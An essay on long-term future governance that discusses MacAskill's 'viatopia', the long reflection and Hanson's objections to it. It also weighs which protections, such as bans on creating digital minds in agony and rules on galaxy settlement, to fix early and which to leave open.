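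If the US Constitution's protection of slave imports had been permanent and perfectly enforced, Americans might still be importing slaves. But terms that are easy to change offer little protection to those who most need it. The European Commission, for example, promised a ban on cages for hens but let the deadline pass. Digital minds and animals face both risks, because they cannot fight to keep a protection that others want to repeal or campaign to change a permanent rule that harms them.

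One response is to keep as many options open as possible. Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* summarises MacAskill's book as arguing that we should not impose our judgments on future generations, who will probably understand more than we do. MacAskill's fallback, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), is that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, we should favour open-minded and "morally exploratory" values over narrow ones.

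Good values may not be enough to keep a society open. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill pays too little attention to the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. This objection seems right for a compromise utopia too, since a ruler may sincerely value open debate and still prevent it from ever changing who rules.

### Aiming for a way station

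In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best ...", as a goal that does not require people to know what the best future looks like. A society might prepare to make good choices before it knows what to choose, just as a teenager can get a good education before knowing what career they want.

MacAskill adapts an idea from Rawls, who thought some "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, are useful whatever else a person wants. For a society, the equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war and make trades. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these conditions. MacAskill calls the list provisional.

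Viatopia could take the form of an older proposal, the long reflection. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, describes a civilisation that spends perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before it takes an irreversible step such as spreading to the stars. Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

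The table compares these ideas with the two approaches MacAskill wants to avoid. One is aiming at a fixed utopia. The other is solving the most urgent problems one by one, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism" and the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering".

| Approach | What people must agree on now | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed utopia | The best final society | They choose badly and cannot change it |
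| One problem at a time | Which problem to solve next | A quick improvement rules out a much better future |
| Long reflection | A pause before irreversible steps | The pause never ends, or someone breaks it |
| Viatopia | Conditions for choosing well later | They disagree about which conditions matter most |

MacAskill points out that utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards now look rather dystopian, and he expects ours would look abhorrent to wiser descendants. He sees much more merit in solving problems one at a time. But he thinks a society facing many huge problems at once needs a way to set priorities, for example when deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

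Piecemeal reformers and supporters of viatopia both want wealth, knowledge and peace, so they will often recommend the same thing. They differ when a benefit now would close off options later. Suppose a rush to settle the nearest thousand galaxies would make everyone alive richer. A piecemeal reformer might approve, while a supporter of viatopia would first ask who would own those galaxies forever.

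### Who gains from waiting

By Ord's figures, even a million-year pause would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies we could otherwise reach. The political difficulties of waiting are much greater than this physical loss.

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that ordinary local decisions add up to changes that are impractical to reverse within a few decades. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something close to a world government. During such a pause, people would also get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the pause might last forever.

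In the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader noted that most of human history was very static compared with the past few centuries, so people may be able to live with little change. Another suggested forbidding only irreversible changes and allowing many that are hard to reverse. But someone else answered that, with enough resources, people could reverse almost anything except extinction. A pause would therefore need a list of forbidden steps, and whoever wrote the list would have great power over everyone else.

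Waiting also favours whoever holds power when it begins. They would control the police, appoint those who run the debate, and have thousands of years to make their position permanent. The preservationist gains too, because every year without space settlement leaves the universe as they want it. The total utilitarian loses almost nothing if the pause ends on time, but would lose nearly everything if it never ended. So each party's view of the pause will depend partly on who can end it.

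Excluded beings may do worst of all, because a pause in space settlement does not stop the harm on Earth. If people reflected for ten thousand years and kept farming as they do now, they would kill about 700 trillion land animals. Someone with a suffering-focused view might also question why a society should keep every option open, since some options are terrible. MacAskill does want viatopia to steer away from dystopias, but people would have to agree on which futures count as dystopias before they had finished reflecting.

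### Which terms to fix early

It makes sense to lock in a term early if delay would create victims or start a race, and to leave it open if people can still correct a mistake later. The table applies these criteria to the main parts of a compromise.

| Fix early | Leave open |
|---|---|
| Nobody may create minds in agony, and inspectors may check | Which systems can feel, and how intensely |
| Nobody may settle galaxies outside an agreed process | What people eventually do with most galaxies |
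| Every party has protection against harmful threats | How the parties divide later gains from trade |
| Weaker parties keep a minimum share and a say in changes | The size of the remaining shares |

Space settlement needs an early rule because probes are very hard to call back. If a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and people change their minds ten years later, their message will take about a thousand years to catch up. But launching a probe doesn't have to determine what happens at its destination. MacAskill describes spacecraft that would build a radio telescope on arrival and listen for instructions. The parties could use such probes to hold galaxies in trust and prevent a race, then decide later how to use the galaxies. A preservationist would want the equipment to be as small as possible, and everyone would need to know who was allowed to send the instructions.

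Even a short list of permanent terms carries some risk. MacAskill warns that a world that first agrees on only a few minimal moral norms could slide into a much more complete lock-in. One precaution is to specify exactly what the enforcers may do and give them no power to extend their own mandate.

Another option is to make protections easier to strengthen than to weaken. For example, a simple majority could extend the ban on agony to a newly recognised kind of mind, but removing a kind of mind from its protection would require consent from independent guardians and nearly every party.

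A rule like this could also preserve excessive caution. A permanent version of the popular ban on creating sentient AI, for example, would rule out happy digital minds as well as miserable ones. The parties could let any ban on creating happy minds expire after a fixed period unless they renewed it, but give the ban on creating minds in agony no expiry date.
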